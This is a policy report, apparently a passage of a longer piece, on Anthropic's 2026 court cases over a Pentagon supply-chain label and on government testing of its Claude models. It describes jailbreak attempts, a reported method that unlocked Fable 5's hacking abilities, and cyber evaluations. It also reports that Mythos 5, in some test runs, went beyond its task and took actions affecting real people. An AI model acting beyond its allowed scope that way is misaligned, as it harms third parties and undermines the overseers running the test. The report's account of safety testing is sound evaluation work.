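Hegseth had used a second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines the risk more broadly. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under that law, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one there and one in California.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation on March 26. The administration then removed the labels and allowed government employees to keep using Claude, PBS reported. But on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the other designation. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering with how the military gets AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States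 Department of War*. Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, MeriTalk noted.

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Michael had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The court found this fear unfounded because a deployed model does not change on its own, Anthropic has no access to it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

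Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them. Michael had complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had attacked its "arrogance". Lin's order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

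The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no kill switch, but Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever. He and Judge Neomi Rao had already seemed skeptical of Anthropic's case in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

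The courts disagree less than it seems about what the two laws mean. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about that law. They do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, while Lin found that it was retaliating for public criticism. The timing doesn't show which is right, because Amodei refused the term and made the criticism in the same statement. The complaints about the press in Michael's memo support Lin's reading, as does the reach of Trump's order, which covered agencies with no role in national security. But the D.C. Circuit was judging a narrower step, the removal of Claude from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and the refused contract term explains that better.

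Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering only intentional and deceptive subversion, and warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her concern is serious because every AI company retrains its models, so on the majority's reading the law could reach any company whose terms the Pentagon disliked.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected on November 20 that the full court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

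### Government business at the end of 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said in mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, while the company was fighting a separate government order that had made it withdraw two models. The Pentagon had given itself 180 days from early March to finish the move. It is unclear whether it met that deadline, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the ban in force.

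Other parts of the government have begun working more closely with Anthropic. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity, and later gave government partners access. Lin cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using it. The NSA belongs to the Department of War, so a Pentagon agency was reportedly adopting an Anthropic model weeks after Hegseth had declared the company a risk. Lin thought such cooperation was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

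Anthropic told investors about the dispute in its S-1, which became public on October 26. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company warned the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic also said its stance on AI safety could bring political backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list many risks in an S-1, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings are not forecasts.

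The loss so far is probably much smaller than the billions Anthropic feared in the spring. That estimate assumed the company would lose all its business with federal agencies and defense contractors, but Lin blocked most of the measures against it within a month. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue in court as evidence that it had suffered no stigma. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. The Pentagon did cancel its contracts with Anthropic, but the July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, far less than the company has raised from investors.

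## What do the US and UK AI institutes do with Anthropic's models?

The US and UK governments each have an institute that tests frontier AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic has given both access to Claude, often before release. Neither institute has the legal power to demand a model or keep one off the market, so for years Anthropic could treat their findings as advice. But in June 2026, another part of the US government showed that it could take a model away.

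### Two institutes and their new names

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. He wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence." It did most of its work with Anthropic under the earlier names.

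The US institute has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It fired one director within days of hiring him in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the institute.

The British institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the government's technology department. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and told it to focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias and free speech.

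That same month the UK government and Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding to explore how Claude could help people find government information and services online. This made the government a possible customer. UK AISI was already testing Claude in 2024, so its access to unreleased models doesn't depend on the memorandum. But a government that hopes to use a company's product has some reason to stay on good terms with the company whose models it is testing.

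### How a test works

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements of this kind with the US government in August 2024, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for sharing the results with the public. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and that it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

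A test starts when the company gives the institute access to a model, sometimes with its safeguards reduced or removed. The May 2026 agreements allow this, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Testers need such a version because they learn little when a model refuses about what it could do for someone who got around its safeguards or stole it.

The testers then measure particular abilities. When the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they assessed its skills in biology and hacking and its ability to develop software and AI on its own. They also tried to get past its safeguards. Anthropic arranged similar attacks on Fable 5, a model it launched to the public in 2026. Testers from the US government, UK AISI, private organizations and Anthropic spent thousands of hours on these attacks in total, according to Anthropic's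 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). They found no "universal jailbreak", a single method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, though Anthropic suspects no model can resist every jailbreak.

The institute reports its findings to the company, which can fix problems before launch. The company then decides whether to release the model. If the institute found something alarming, it could warn ministers or the public, but it could not stop the launch itself.

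### What UK AISI found in 2026

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, gives detailed results for the first version of Mythos. The institute began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

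Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first scouting to full takeover. It estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview got ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). It was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

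A month later, a newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could partly be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress because no model had finished that test before. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

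The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones, because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against strong defenses. However, the model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so an attacker willing to pay for more tokens would probably get further than the testers did.

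In its most recent published test of a Claude model, UK AISI gave Mythos 5, a successor, another capture-the-flag challenge with internet access on and its hacking safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). On July 28, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

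This doesn't show how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in ordinary use, because the testers gave it a hacking task and removed protections. But they found the behavior more than six weeks after Anthropic launched the model, which is a good reason to keep testing models after release.

### How voluntary testing became less voluntary

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the Trump administration's new arrangements for frontier models as a "de facto" licensing system. Formally, they are voluntary. The White House's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to design a "voluntary framework" for early access and ruled out using it to create a mandatory license.

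Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer than those partners. The framework applies to models above a certain level of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which ones qualify. It might not cover a model that is dangerous mainly because of its knowledge of biology.

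The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency in charge. They only have to consult NIST, so the institute that had tested Claude since 2024 got a smaller role than you would expect given its experience. The order also focuses on hacking, which is narrower than the testing Anthropic had requested in March 2025.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

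The government's letter didn't detail its concern, but Anthropic understood it to be about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon and five other companies had found a method that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Both accounts could be true, since a method that had found only minor flaws so far might still be able to find more serious ones.

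Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that in late June the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of government-approved organizations. The administration lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1. Anthropic also committed to give the government more access to models before release, according to GovCon Wire.

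OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and got approval for a broad release on July 8. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, treats this as evidence that the June order had frightened other companies into compliance. That seems likely, though OpenAI may also have wanted to be cautious with a powerful model.

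Unlike a license, the arrangement doesn't assure a company that it may sell its product, and in that respect it is worse for companies. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch but still forced the model off the market days or weeks later. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any permit system that had no basis in a statute. But a company whose best product is offline has a strong reason to make a deal before a court can rule.

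### Would binding rules work better?

Testing is voluntary, so UK AISI can do nothing if a company withholds a model. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on September 1, it had not let the institute test the model first, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out, and American testers did get access. It is unclear whether this was Anthropic's own choice, and Conner leaves open whether the US framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

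The Congressional Research Service warned that the review may not last long enough to identify a model's risks. But a longer review would delay sales and keep useful security tools from the people defending networks.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, which makes all of this hard to judge. It has a fair reason to hide the tests, because developers could train models to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules on who must take part and how a company can appeal. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president secretly granting one political party early access to a model and denying it to the other. There is no sign that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect without published rules.

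CAISI has also become less open. In August, Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports on some AI systems. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three of CAISI's senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). ABC News found critics who feared that the White House would alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry, and others who thought that being closer to Trump could bring the center more money and influence.

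The June order against Anthropic had already raised the question of political motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary and said it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked. The suspicion was reasonable, because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk three months earlier. Yet the Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, accepted that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

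The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, draws the opposite conclusion from the risk of political abuse. It wants companies to keep sharing models voluntarily because it expects any official checkpoint to become a political tool. This argument is less convincing because the government can already block a model without a new law, as it did in June with export controls. Congress could reduce the danger by defining when the government may act.

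Amodei argued for such a law that same month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing frontier models to airplanes, which regulators can ground if they fail safety tests. His proposal would require developers to let a qualified outside party test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model only because of those risks, and the law would include protections against political favoritism. The testers could be a public agency or private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

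He explained that Anthropic had asked only for transparency because rules written too early might have missed the real dangers. Mythos Preview's hacking abilities persuaded him that the dangers were now clear enough to regulate. His proposal would fix the two biggest faults of the June order, its vague grounds and its lack of protection against favoritism. The proposal's computing threshold is weaker. Tech Policy Press notes that developers can stay under such a threshold, and that training after the main run can change a model's abilities with little computing power.

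The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress looked weaker than Amodei's essay. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. Evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They have a point about the evaluators, since a company could choose a lenient one if no license is required.

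The court requirement is easier to defend. It would protect companies from an order like the one in June, which came without an explanation or a hearing. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a model that nobody has yet misused, and testing before release is meant to allow action before anyone misuses it. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would revise it.
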